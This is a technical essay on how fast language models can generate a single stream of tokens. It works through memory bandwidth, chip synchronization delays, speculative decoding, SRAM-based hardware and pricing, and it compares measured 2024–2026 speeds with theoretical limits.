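Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. At 16 bits per weight, they take up 140 GB. Nvidia's H100 reads memory at 3.3 TB/s, so m is 140 GB / 3.3 TB/s, or 42.4 milliseconds, and a is 0.32 milliseconds.

| GPUs | Reading (ms) | Waiting (ms) | Tokens per second |
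|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 82 |

The first row is hypothetical, since 140 GB doesn't fit into the 80 GB of one H100. The fastest arrangement uses 26 GPUs. With 400, the stream runs at about a third of that speed. In practice, the decline would be less steep at very large N, because engineers would replace the ring with a tree-shaped network, which has shorter delays.

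The scaling rules follow from the first term of the formula, which is the larger one for big models. Since m is inversely proportional to memory bandwidth, speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth about doubles the speed. Reducing the delay of each message to an eighth would nearly quadruple the speed. m is also proportional to the number of weights P. The number of layers, and therefore a, grows roughly with the fourth root of P in one well-studied family of models. The time per token is then proportional to P^(1/6) × P^(1/3), which is the square root of P, so a model with four times as many weights runs at about half the speed.

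These rules assume that the operator picks the best number of GPUs each time. They agree fairly well with some measurements. Google's engineers got the time per token down to 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for versions of the PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Starting from the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger ones.

The simplified model underestimates the cost of running fast. It assumes unlimited network bandwidth, so its fastest arrangement costs only about three times as much per token as its cheapest. Erdil's full model accounts for limited bandwidth, the context, and the delays of Nvidia's standard communication software. That software takes 6.8 microseconds to start a synchronization, and the GPU takes about 4 more to launch each calculation. Llama 405B has 126 layers with four synchronizations each, or 504 per pass.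 At 10.8 microseconds apiece, these take 5.4 milliseconds, so even with infinitely fast memory, one copy could not produce more than about 184 tokens per second.

Newer chips therefore speed up a single stream less than their specifications suggest. In the full model, the top speed of Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights rises from 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a gain of 45 percent over two generations.

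### Getting several tokens from one pass

The calculations so far assume that each pass produces one token. With speculative decoding, a pass of the large model can produce more than one, because a smaller model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it generates a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

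If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the draft has γ tokens, Erdil gives the average yield as (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens per round. With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, that is 2.95 tokens. If a pass of the small model takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large one, drafting four tokens and checking them takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary pass, so tokens are generated 2.1 times as fast. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, which often doubles the speed.

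The benefit of longer drafts is limited because an early mistake makes everything after it useless. At α = 0.8, even an endless draft that took no time to produce would yield only five tokens per pass. With speculative decoding, Erdil's top speeds on H100s are 122 tokens per second for Llama 405B on 48 GPUs and 189 for Llama 70B on 24, both with 8-bit weights.

### What different memory and faster links could achieve

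Erdil's figure of 122 tokens per second for Llama 405B includes speculative decoding but is still far below the 776 in the Nvidia study. Most of the gap comes from the synchronization delay. If the worked example used Erdil's 10.8 microseconds instead of 1.5, the answer would drop from 740 tokens per second to about 205. Erdil used the delays of Nvidia's standard software, while Davies and colleagues based theirs on the fastest links that engineers had demonstrated. Erdil's figure is therefore closer to what an operator could get from H100s with ordinary software, and the Nvidia figure is closer to what hardware might allow after a lot of engineering.

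The Nvidia researchers call their model LIMINAL. It describes a chip only by its arithmetic rate, its memory size and bandwidth, and its synchronization delay, which lets them calculate speeds for chips that nobody has built. They assume a delay of 0.2 microseconds for small groups and 1.5 microseconds for groups of more than 16 chips. They also assume that software wastes no time and that each weight is ready when the arithmetic units need it. For one stream with a context of 4,000 tokens and memory of the current HBM3 type, they calculated these speeds in tokens per second:

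| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

Going from 8 chips to 128 makes Llama 405B nine times as fast with 16 times the hardware, while the smaller Llama gains only a factor of a little over four. The smaller model takes less time to read, so a larger part of each pass goes to waiting. (The study also calculates how many tokens these systems produce in total when they serve many streams, which is a separate question.)

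More bandwidth would help the larger model. The researchers consider chips with HBM4, the next generation of stacked memory, at 18 TB/s, and chips with memory stacked directly on the processor at 30 TB/s. A chip that uses only SRAM would reach 117 TB/s. The next table applies the formula to Llama 405B on 128 chips, leaving out the context.

| Memory | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Memory per chip | Tokens per second at 1.5 µs delay | Tokens per second at 0.2 µs delay |
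|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 | 96 GB | 740 | 1,150 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 GB | 1,350 | 3,980 |
| Memory stacked on the processor | 30 | 36 GB | 1,490 | 5,520 |
| SRAM | 117 | 0.5 GB | 1,680 | 9,740 |

For HBM4 at the longer delay, a pass takes 405 GB / (128 × 18 TB/s) = 0.18 milliseconds plus the same 0.57 milliseconds of waiting, for a total of 0.74 milliseconds. The chips spend three quarters of that time waiting. Shortening the delay to 0.2 microseconds cuts the waiting to 0.08 milliseconds and raises the speed to about 4,000 passes per second.

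The two improvements reinforce each other. HBM4 alone multiplies the speed by 1.8 and faster synchronization alone by 1.6, but together they multiply it by 5.4. With HBM3, reading is the larger part of the pass, so shortening the delay has a limited effect. If the delay stays at 1.5 microseconds, this model cannot exceed 1,760 tokens per second with any of the faster memories, because the waiting alone takes 0.57 milliseconds per pass.

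The SRAM row is hypothetical. Each chip holds half a gigabyte, so the weights alone would need about 800 chips, and synchronizing that many in 0.2 microseconds would be much harder than synchronizing 128. The study's other design is a whole-wafer chip with 11 GB of memory and 2,250 TB/s of bandwidth. Llama 405B's weights would fill 37 of these wafers, and the synchronization delay of 0.8 microseconds would limit the model to about 3,300 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues expect near-future designs to reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with contexts of 128,000 tokens.

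All these figures are upper limits, and real hardware ran well below them in the original study's own checks. The researchers timed one multiplication from Llama 405B on an H100. It took 736 microseconds instead of the predicted 146, mainly because the calculation took time to start and the chip often had to wait for data. They also compared their predictions for whole models with a detailed simulation of a commercial chip, and the predictions were 1.6 to 2.3 times the simulated speeds. For Llama 405B, they predicted 495 tokens per second, while the simulated speed was 283.

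*LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the study, looks more accurate. It reports an average error of 7.6 percent against language models running on existing hardware. A single multiplication started on its own is a harsh test, because software for whole models can prepare many calculations in advance. Even so, such a small error is hard to reconcile with gaps of 1.6 to 2.3 times unless the revised model accounts for more of the overhead or covers systems with better software.

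### What 10,000 tokens per second would require

The original study concluded that hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second, but that 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. At 10,000 tokens per second, each pass has to finish in 0.1 milliseconds. For Llama 405B, the chips would spend 0.076 milliseconds of that waiting, even at 0.2 microseconds per synchronization. That leaves 0.024 milliseconds for the 128 chips to read 405 GB, which requires 130 TB/s per chip, more than the study's SRAM design provides.

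A smaller model makes this much easier. Llama 70B, with 70 billion 8-bit weights and 80 layers, would spend 0.048 milliseconds per token waiting at the shorter delay and 0.030 milliseconds reading its weights from HBM4, so it would run at almost 13,000 tokens per second. The delay matters more than the memory, because with a delay of 1.5 microseconds the model could not reach 2,800 tokens per second however fast its memory was.

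Designers can also keep the model large but use only part of it for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the weights belong to separate groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. Most of its layers have 256 experts and use eight for each token, plus one that every token shares. The original study's 661 tokens per second matches the formula only if the chips read all 671 billion weights for every token, but a single stream needs only some of them for each token.

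Sankaralingam, one of the study's authors, corrects this in his slides, *Serving Intelligence*. He counts 61 billion active weights for DeepSeek-V3 and gives a speed of 2,400 tokens per second on 128 chips, more than three times the earlier figure. The speed of Llama 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, hardly changes, at 780 tokens per second. The correction matters for forecasts because a mixture-of-experts model can have a very large total number of weights and still run quickly.

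The fastest model in the slides is OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B, which has 116 billion weights and uses 5 billion of them for each token. Sankaralingam puts its speed at 3,200 tokens per second on 8 chips and 5,000 on 128. At 5,000 tokens per second, each token takes 0.2 milliseconds, and reading the active weights and a long context takes less than 0.02 milliseconds of that. Nearly all the rest must be delay, which is why using 16 times as many chips makes the model only 1.6 times as fast.

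Sankaralingam concludes that established technology can easily reach 5,000 tokens per second, but that 50,000 to 100,000 would need new algorithms and more flexible hardware. His conclusion sounds more optimistic than the original study's in large part because he counts active weights and adds smaller models. He gives no reason in his slides to expect Llama 405B to reach 5,000 tokens per second with current memory.

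Speculative decoding is one algorithm that could help, because it spreads both the reading and the waiting over several tokens. If it doubled the speed of Llama 405B on the HBM4 system with the shorter delay, the stream would reach about 8,000 tokens per second, and a modest further improvement would take it past 10,000. The study's threshold is a limit on ordinary generation with large models, and it could move quickly if drafting improves.

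### Common mistakes in the calculation

The most serious mistake is to divide a model's operations per token by the chips' rated operations per second. For Llama 405B on 128 chips, this gives 0.0028 milliseconds per token, or 355,000 tokens per second, almost 500 times the correct answer of 740. The method works for estimating throughput when a large batch keeps the arithmetic units busy.

Leaving out the delays causes a smaller error at first, but the error grows with the number of chips. In the same example, reading alone would allow about 1,260 tokens per second, which is 1.7 times what the full formula gives. With ten times as many chips, reading alone would allow 12,600 tokens per second, while the full formula gives about 1,550. Even that lower figure assumes that 1,280 chips could synchronize as quickly as 128.

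Context memory is often small for a single short conversation, so it is easy to overlook. At 128,000 tokens, it slows one stream of Llama 405B by only 4 percent, but it slows Llama 70B on eight chips from 486 to 378 tokens per second. In a batch, the contexts can take up more memory than the weights. Davies and colleagues estimate that the contexts of 32 users at 64,000 tokens each would take up 504 GB for Llama 405B, so the chips would have to read more context than weights for every token.

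Storing weights in fewer bits can also save less time than the formula predicts. At 4 bits instead of 16, the chip reads a quarter as much data, so a stream limited by memory should run about four times as fast. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested this on Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre GPU. At 16 bits, a token took 62.3 milliseconds, close to the limit set by memory. Two common 4-bit methods took 59.4 and 45.2 milliseconds, which is only 5 and 38 percent faster. A third, with code tuned for the chip, took 17.4 milliseconds, close to the expected fourfold speedup.

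Calculating the speed of a mixture-of-experts model from its active weights is wrong for a large batch, because different tokens use different experts and the chips have to read every expert that any token in the batch uses. If each token uses a random fraction 1/s of the experts, Erdil's formula for the fraction that a batch of b tokens uses is 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b. For DeepSeek-V3, s is 256/8, or 32, so one stream uses 3 percent of these experts, a batch of 32 uses 64 percent, and a batch of 100 uses 96 percent. With a batch of 100, the chips read almost the whole model for every token, and the speed of each stream falls from 2,400 tokens per second towards the 661 in the original study. The extra contexts slow it further.

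## Checking the calculation against measured speeds

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its largest models, at up to 750 tokens per second in a single stream. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives this as up to 14 times the speed of its Standard service, which implies about 54 tokens per second for Standard. The comparisons with human reading and typing above use these two speeds. Both are based on the seller's own figures, and "up to" means that many requests may run slower. OpenAI did not state the model's size, the context length or the number of users sharing the hardware, and it opened the service only to a small group of customers.

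Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors, supplied the chips. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, compared the service with speeds published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The service was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens per second for those models.

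A successor, GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast, went on general sale in October. IT之家's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026) reports that it runs at up to eight times the speed of GPT-6.1 Sol's Standard service, but gives no figure in tokens per second. The new version may not use Cerebras hardware. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Cerebras stock hits post-IPO low, tumbling 20% for the week* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it runs on Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Cerebras was still a close partner, which doesn't settle which hardware the new version uses.

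Smaller models run much faster. In August, Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips based on technology licensed from the company Groq. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on it with Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, at a context of 100,000 tokens. The figure is the median of 50 requests, sent one at a time to a private endpoint. The fastest public service for the same model reached 870 tokens per second, but it shared its hardware among customers, so the fourfold gap overstates the chips' advantage. Nvidia also demonstrated 10,996 tokens per second, a figure its speaker described as self-reported. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the rack was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius planned to be the first to offer it.

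### Why these systems keep the weights in SRAM

Both designs hold the model's weights in SRAM on the chip, which avoids fetching them from HBM for every token. The drawback is that this memory is small. A Cerebras wafer has 44 GB and a Groq chip about 500 MB, while one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has 288 GB of HBM. The following table shows how much hardware it takes to store a model's weights at 8 bits each, with no memory left over for the context.

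| Weights in the model | Cerebras wafers | Groq chips | Groq racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion | 1 | 62 | 1 |
| 405 billion | 10 | 810 | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 23 | 2,000 | 8 |
| 2 trillion | 46 | 4,000 | 16 |

Seven Rubin GPUs could hold the largest of these models. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't solve the problem, because the system still has to store every expert. Nvidia has published no benchmark of a model with trillions of weights running on LPX alone, and Tom's Hardware notes that the presentation left out this case.

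Gemma on the Groq rack is the best test of the time-per-token formula, because both the model's size and the hardware's specifications are public. The rack's total memory bandwidth is 40 petabytes (40,000 terabytes) per second. Dividing that by the 31 GB of weights gives 1.3 million tokens per second, almost 400 times the measured speed.

The total is the wrong number to use here. Pravda.ru's *ИИ-агенты перестают шифроваться*, which relays Nvidia's account, describes the rack as a pipeline, so only the chips that a token has reached are reading weights for it. If the token visits the chips strictly one at a time:

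- Each chip reads 40,000 TB/s / 256 = 156 TB/s.
- Reading all the weights in turn takes 31 GB / 156 TB/s = 0.198 milliseconds.
- Passing through 256 chips at 350 nanoseconds per link takes 0.090 milliseconds.

The total is 0.288 milliseconds per token, or about 3,470 tokens per second, within 2 percent of the measurement. The match is partly luck, because the estimate assumes 8-bit weights, leaves out the time to read a context of 100,000 tokens, and would rise to about 4,500 tokens per second with only the 62 chips that the weights need. But it shows that the speed comes from the bandwidth of each chip. One Rubin GPU reads about 21.5 TB/s, according to a comparison Cerebras made at the same event, so it would need 1.4 milliseconds to read the same weights.

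The demonstration at 10,996 tokens per second averaged 0.091 milliseconds per token, less than half the time this estimate gives for reading the weights. Nvidia must have split each layer across several chips, stored the weights in fewer bits, or produced more than one token per pass.

There is less evidence for larger models. A headline in Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* gives a speed of 969 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B on Cerebras. This is less than a third of the limit of about 3,300 that Davies and colleagues calculated for a model of this size on a wafer-scale design. Their calculation assumed perfect software and a wafer with a different memory size from Cerebras's.

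Erdil's pessimistic estimates have held up better on GPUs. He estimated a top speed on H100s of 122 tokens per second for Llama 405B and 189 for Llama 70B. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, gives 68.2 tokens per second for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 2.5 times that, or 170, for its fast mode. Webull cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of roughly 100 to 200 for frontier models on Blackwell, the GPU generation before Rubin. But if SemiAnalysis is right about the hardware behind GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast, GPUs are probably well past this range. Eight times a Standard speed of 54 would be about 430 tokens per second, though the newer model's Standard speed may be different.

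### Dividing the work between two kinds of chip

GPUs are still better at processing long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and at storing long contexts. Nvidia therefore sells the Groq rack as an addition to a rack of Rubin GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, the GPUs process the prompt and build the KV cache, then the Groq chips generate the answer. Cerebras has agreed on a similar split with AMD, whose GPUs will process the prompts.

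A second arrangement splits each layer between the GPUs and the Groq chips. The GPUs handle attention, which looks up the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, and the Groq chips handle the feed-forward part, which multiplies by fixed weights. The long context can then stay in the GPUs' large memory, but data has to cross between the two racks within each layer. In a third arrangement, a small model on the Groq chips drafts tokens and a large model on the GPUs checks them. Nvidia itself measured these methods at roughly three to five times the speed of Rubin GPUs alone, for a model with two trillion weights and a context of 400,000 tokens.

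Groq chips can also work without GPUs when the output is very short. Pravda.ru reports Nvidia results in which Gemma 4 31B judged whether the actions of other AI agents were safe. Each decision took about 50 milliseconds on LPX and 600 on GPUs. The GPUs were H100s and a workstation card, both older than Rubin. Most of the time was spent reading the input, so these results can't be converted into a stream speed.

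### How speculative decoding preserves quality

Nvidia's third arrangement is a form of speculative decoding, which also works on ordinary hardware. The rule for accepting drafted tokens preserves the large model's quality. Let p be the large model's probability for a drafted token and q the small model's. If p is at least as large as q, the software always keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws the replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does, in proportion to the difference.

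A case with only two possible tokens shows why the text doesn't get worse. Suppose the small model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The small model drafts "tea" 60 percent of the time, and the software keeps it in half of those cases (0.3/0.6), so "tea" appears 30 percent of the time. In the other half, the software replaces it with "coffee". These replacements and the 40 percent of drafts that were already "coffee" add up to 70 percent. These are exactly the large model's probabilities.

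Erdil's formula gave a speed-up of about 2.1 times for a typical pair of models. The method requires extra arithmetic, since the large model also processes the tokens that the software then throws away. On a GPU serving one stream, this adds almost no time because the arithmetic units are mostly idle. In a large batch they are already busy, so the gain shrinks or disappears.

SRAM chips have less spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafted tokens. The Groq rack performs 315 × 10^15 operations and reads 40 × 10^15 bytes per second, or about eight operations per byte. At 8 bits per weight, one token needs two operations per byte, so checking four tokens together keeps the arithmetic units busy. Google's TPU v5e, at 240 operations per byte, could check about 120 tokens together. This may be one reason Nvidia's arrangement drafts tokens on the Groq chips and checks them on the GPUs.

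### Software gains that change the model's output

Other ways to speed up a stream change what the model writes, so an operator has to test whether the results are still good enough. The simplest is to store the weights in fewer bits. In the test on Nvidia's L4 described earlier, going from 16 bits to 4 sped up generation by anywhere from 5 percent to 3.6 times, depending on the software. Weights have to be rounded because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Methods for 4-bit storage usually rescale each small group of weights to reduce the rounding error. The remaining errors can change which token the model picks, and every later token is then generated from the changed text.

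On SRAM systems, storing each weight in fewer bits also lets a model fit on fewer chips. In the estimate for Gemma, using 4 bits instead of 8 would cut the reading time from 0.198 to 0.099 milliseconds. The model would run twice as fast on 128 chips, but only 1.5 times as fast if it stayed spread over 256, because the delays between chips would not change.

Operators can also gain speed by using a smaller model, which has fewer weights to read and usually fewer layers to run in sequence. Developers often make one by distillation, training it to imitate the outputs of a larger model. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes Codex-Spark, a small programming model released by OpenAI in February 2026, which writes over 1,000 tokens per second on a Cerebras wafer chip. Edwards reports that this was about 15 times as fast as its predecessor, but the change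 of hardware accounts for part of that. Six months later, Cerebras was running the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. The smaller model loses some quality, and OpenAI itself calls Codex-Spark "less-capable" in *Speed*, a page of its developer documentation.

A diffusion language model works on many tokens at once instead of producing them one after another. It starts with a block of blank or random tokens and improves all of them together over several passes. If it finishes 64 tokens in 16 passes, it produces four tokens per pass, and the speed-up is fourfold if each pass takes as long as an ordinary one. But the model chooses each token in a pass without knowing which others it will choose in that pass, so the results may not fit together. Suppose a sentence could continue equally well with "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that picks both words independently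 will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Further passes can repair such errors, but each one reduces the speed-up. Speculative decoding avoids this problem because the large model checks each guess against the tokens before it.

A model can also finish sooner by generating fewer tokens. *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September, to be about 70 percent more token-efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol on programming work. This could mean that Astra used 70 percent fewer tokens, or that it did 70 percent more work per token and so used about 41 percent fewer. If Sol needs 20,000 tokens for a problem, Astra would need about 6,000 on the first reading and 11,800 on the second.

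Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists the faster version of Astra at 84 tokens per second. At that speed, the problem would take 71 to 140 seconds. Sol would take about six minutes on Standard and 27 seconds on Ultrafast. Astra's shorter reasoning therefore makes up for much of the difference in token speed. It doesn't seem to have reduced quality, since Astra scored 57.7 percent on a test of command-line tasks and Sol scored 37.3 percent.

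But reasoning doesn't get shorter with every release. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol used about 10 to 30 percent more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol and scored four points higher on Artificial Analysis' index of model capability. A developer that makes reasoning more efficient can use the savings to finish sooner or to solve harder problems, and OpenAI seems to have chosen harder problems here.

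### What customers pay for speed

OpenAI's prices show how expensive speed is. OpenAI charges for faster service in credits, and the multiples below come from an edition of its *Speed* documentation that covers two models. The prices for GPT-6.1 Sol come from IT之家. The last column applies the idealized rule credited to Steinhardt, under which doubling the cost per token makes a stream four times as fast.

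| Service | Price, as a multiple of Standard | Speed, as a multiple of Standard | Speed under the idealized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, fast mode | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5, fast mode | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | 6 | up to 8 | 36 |

Customers get far less speed for their money than the rule predicts. The rule leaves out the fixed delays between chips, and prices include the seller's margin. OpenAI may charge more for a fast service because it is scarce, so the table is weak evidence about costs.

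It also shows that speed has become cheaper. Ultrafast, at least at its maximum, raises the speed by more than the price, while Fast mode did the opposite. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* gives the Standard price as $10 per million output tokens, so Ultrafast costs $60. Vercel lists the faster version of Astra at $100 per million, though Artificial Analysis rates Astra only one point higher than Sol.

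The same model can now run at very different speeds. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times its Standard speed, or about 134 tokens per second. Standard runs at 54 tokens per second and Ultrafast at 750, so a statement about how fast the model runs could be wrong by a factor of 14 if it doesn't name the service.

### How far present speeds are from the limit

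The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, argued that the language models of 2025 were far from the limits set by physics and statistics. His example was a version of Llama with 70 billion weights that wrote a program in 1,500 milliseconds on Cerebras hardware, at 1,500 tokens per second. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if a combination of improvements cut this to about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster.

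Several of his improvements are described above, such as fewer bits per weight, distillation and shorter reasoning. He also proposed merging several layers into one wide layer, designing programming languages that need fewer tokens, and building chips with one model's weights hardwired into the circuits. Cooling the chips harder would allow higher clock rates. To recover the lost quality, he suggested running ten copies in parallel and using another model to pick the best result. He gave no measurements of what these steps would achieve, separately or together.

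The new speeds allow a partial test of the calculation. At 1,500 tokens per second, the program in Gwern's example can have been at most 2,250 tokens long. The Groq rack would write that many tokens in 656 milliseconds at the speed Artificial Analysis measured, and in 205 milliseconds at the speed of Nvidia's demonstration. These speeds are 2.3 and 7.3 times the speed in Gwern's example, but the model is less than half the size of the one in his example.

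In 10 milliseconds, the rack produces 34 tokens at the measured speed and 110 at the demonstrated one. To reach Gwern's target on this hardware, a 2,250-token program would have to shrink to 110 tokens at most, or the model would have to produce about 20 tokens in the time it now takes to produce one. Gwern expected something like this, since he imagined a model with a vocabulary so large that a few tokens would make up a whole program. But nobody has shown that a model can write good programs that way. He also described programs written in under 100 milliseconds, which would require only about twice the demonstrated speed. Speculative decoding often provides roughly that gain, but the demonstration may already have used it.

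Gwern's proposal to run chips faster with more cooling has already worked to some extent. Cerebras said at the August event that its new system, the CS4, generates tokens twice as fast as the one before. Webull attributes part of the gain to running the existing chips much harder and cites an estimate of 125 to 135 kilowatts for a rack with three wafers. Performance per watt improved only modestly. Operators can evidently gain some speed by using more power and cooling, but this isn't evidence that a chip in a pool of coolant could reach the 100 gigahertz Gwern imagined.

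Gwern's improvements also overlap, so multiplying their gains would overstate the total speedup. Distillation and fewer bits both reduce the time spent reading weights, and once that time is short, further cuts make little difference. In the Gemma estimate, even a model with no weights to read would spend 0.090 milliseconds per token moving data between 256 chips, which limits it to about 11,000 tokens per second. Going beyond that requires fewer or faster links, or more tokens per pass. Gwern's general claim that much faster models are possible looks sound, and Nvidia's results have strengthened it, but his figure of 10 milliseconds is still a guess.

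### Stream speeds by date

The table below lists the speeds by date and separates frontier models, the most capable of their time, from small ones. Llama 3.1 405B counts as a frontier model here because it was close to the best when Meta released it in July 2024.

| Date | Model and service | Class | Tokens per second | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 or later | Llama 3.1 405B, Cerebras | Frontier | 969 | Headline listed by Gwern |
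| 2025 | Llama 70B, Cerebras | Small | 1,500 | Benchmark cited by Gwern |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, standard | Frontier | 68 | Edwards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | Frontier | about 170 | Calculated from Edwards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, Cerebras | Small | over 1,000 | Techzine |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | Frontier | about 54 | Calculated from OpenAI |
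| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Frontier | up to 750 | Claimed by OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, fastest public service | Small | 870 | Artificial Analysis |
| August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | Small | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, one request at a time |
| August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX demonstration | Small | 10,996 | Claimed by Nvidia |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, fast version | Frontier | 84 | Listed by Vercel |

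Among the frontier rows, speed rose 4.4 times in six months, from Claude Opus 4.6 in fast mode to GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast. That is equivalent to about 19 times a year, but it is weak evidence of a trend, because the two models come from different companies and most of the jump probably reflects a move to Cerebras chips, which an operator can make only once. Llama 405B had already run faster on Cerebras hardware than GPT-5.6 Sol does. A month after GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast, OpenAI's new flagship was available at 84 tokens per second.

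The small models don't give a clear trend either. Between Llama 70B and Gemma 31B, the measured speed rose 2.3 times while the number of weights fell by the same factor. Speed times weights is about 105 trillion weights per second in both cases, so the reduction in size alone could explain the entire gain. Under Erdil's square-root rule, the difference in size would explain a factor of 1.5 and leave another factor of 1.5 for better hardware. Gemma's long context also slowed it down, and the two systems may have used different numbers of bits per weight.

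The table supports a range of speeds for 2026. Ordinary services ran frontier models at roughly 50 to 100 tokens per second, special hardware ran one frontier model at 750, and a small model reached a few thousand when it had a rack to itself. These figures don't give a doubling time, because that would require the speed of one model, or of equally capable models, under the same conditions on several dates.

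The next large increase in speed could come from the CS4. Webull cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that frontier models will run on the CS4 at about 4,000 tokens per second per user. If the CS4 is twice as fast as its predecessor, as Cerebras claims, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 750 tokens per second on the older system, that model would reach 1,500 on the CS4. Getting from 1,500 to 4,000 would take a further factor of 2.7, which would have to come from better software or a model that is easier to run.

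## Working out what more chips buy

Extra chips can speed up one stream, run more streams, or train models sooner or on more data. Speeding up one stream is the first use to stop benefiting, because synchronization delays limit its speed however many chips share the work.

The hardware sets no such limit on the number of streams, since a second system does as much work as the first. Adding streams stops helping when there are no more separate tasks to give them. A training run can use far more chips than a single stream can, but it also has a limit, because each weight update has to follow the one before.

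### One fast stream or thousands of slow ones

Calculations by Davies and colleagues show how much speed per stream an operator gives up by running many streams at once. With a context of 4,000 tokens, 128 chips can run Llama 405B as a single stream at 776 tokens per second. They can also produce a total of 337,000 tokens per second at 28 tokens per second per stream, which works out to about 12,000 streams. Running that many streams makes each one 28 times slower but increases total output 434-fold.

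Trading speed per stream for total output is a much worse deal with long contexts. With a context of 128,000 tokens, a single stream runs at 743 tokens per second, while filling the memory allows about 380 streams at 42 tokens per second each, or 16,000 in total. Each stream is 18 times slower, and total output is only 22 times higher.

Memory explains most of the difference. The 128 chips hold about 12 terabytes, and the weights take up only 0.4 terabytes. The rest can hold roughly 12,000 contexts of 1 GB each, but only a few hundred of 34 GB each. The speed of 42 tokens per second also follows from the memory, because a chip that reads 4 terabytes per second needs 24 milliseconds to read all its 96 GB, which it must do for every token. With short contexts, there are so many streams that the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Each token needs about 844 billion operations, including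 the work on the context, so computing one token for each of 12,000 streams takes 35 milliseconds.

These are the two ends of the range, and most operators would choose something in between. The formula for time per token gives the following speeds for the same chips and model. The first and last rows differ slightly from the study's figures because of the units the study uses.

| Streams | Speed of each, 4,000-token context | Total | Speed of each, 128,000-token context | Total |
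|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 735 | 735 | 702 | 702 |
| 10 | 725 | 7,250 | 495 | 4,950 |
| 100 | 639 | 63,900 | 126 | 12,600 |
| 1,000 | 286 | 286,000 | does not fit | – |
| 12,000 | 28 | 336,000 | does not fit | – |

With short contexts, running a hundred streams at once makes each only 13 percent slower than a single stream would be, and the system produces 87 times as much. A thousand streams produce 85 percent of the maximum output, and each runs ten times as fast as it would among 12,000. Davies and colleagues found a similar tradeoff for Llama 70B, where lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raised output per watt nearly 30-fold.

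The estimates in the middle rows are optimistic, because the formula uses the same delay for every synchronization, regardless of how much data the chips exchange. With one stream, the chips combine lists of about 16 kilobytes. With a thousand streams, the lists grow to 16 megabytes, which take noticeably longer to send.

Joining the chips into one large system also raises total output. Sixteen separate systems of eight chips would each need a copy of the weights, and the copies would fill about half of the memory. At 128,000 tokens of context, the separate systems would together produce about 8,300 tokens per second, roughly half of what the joined system produces.

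### What quick responses cost on a real server

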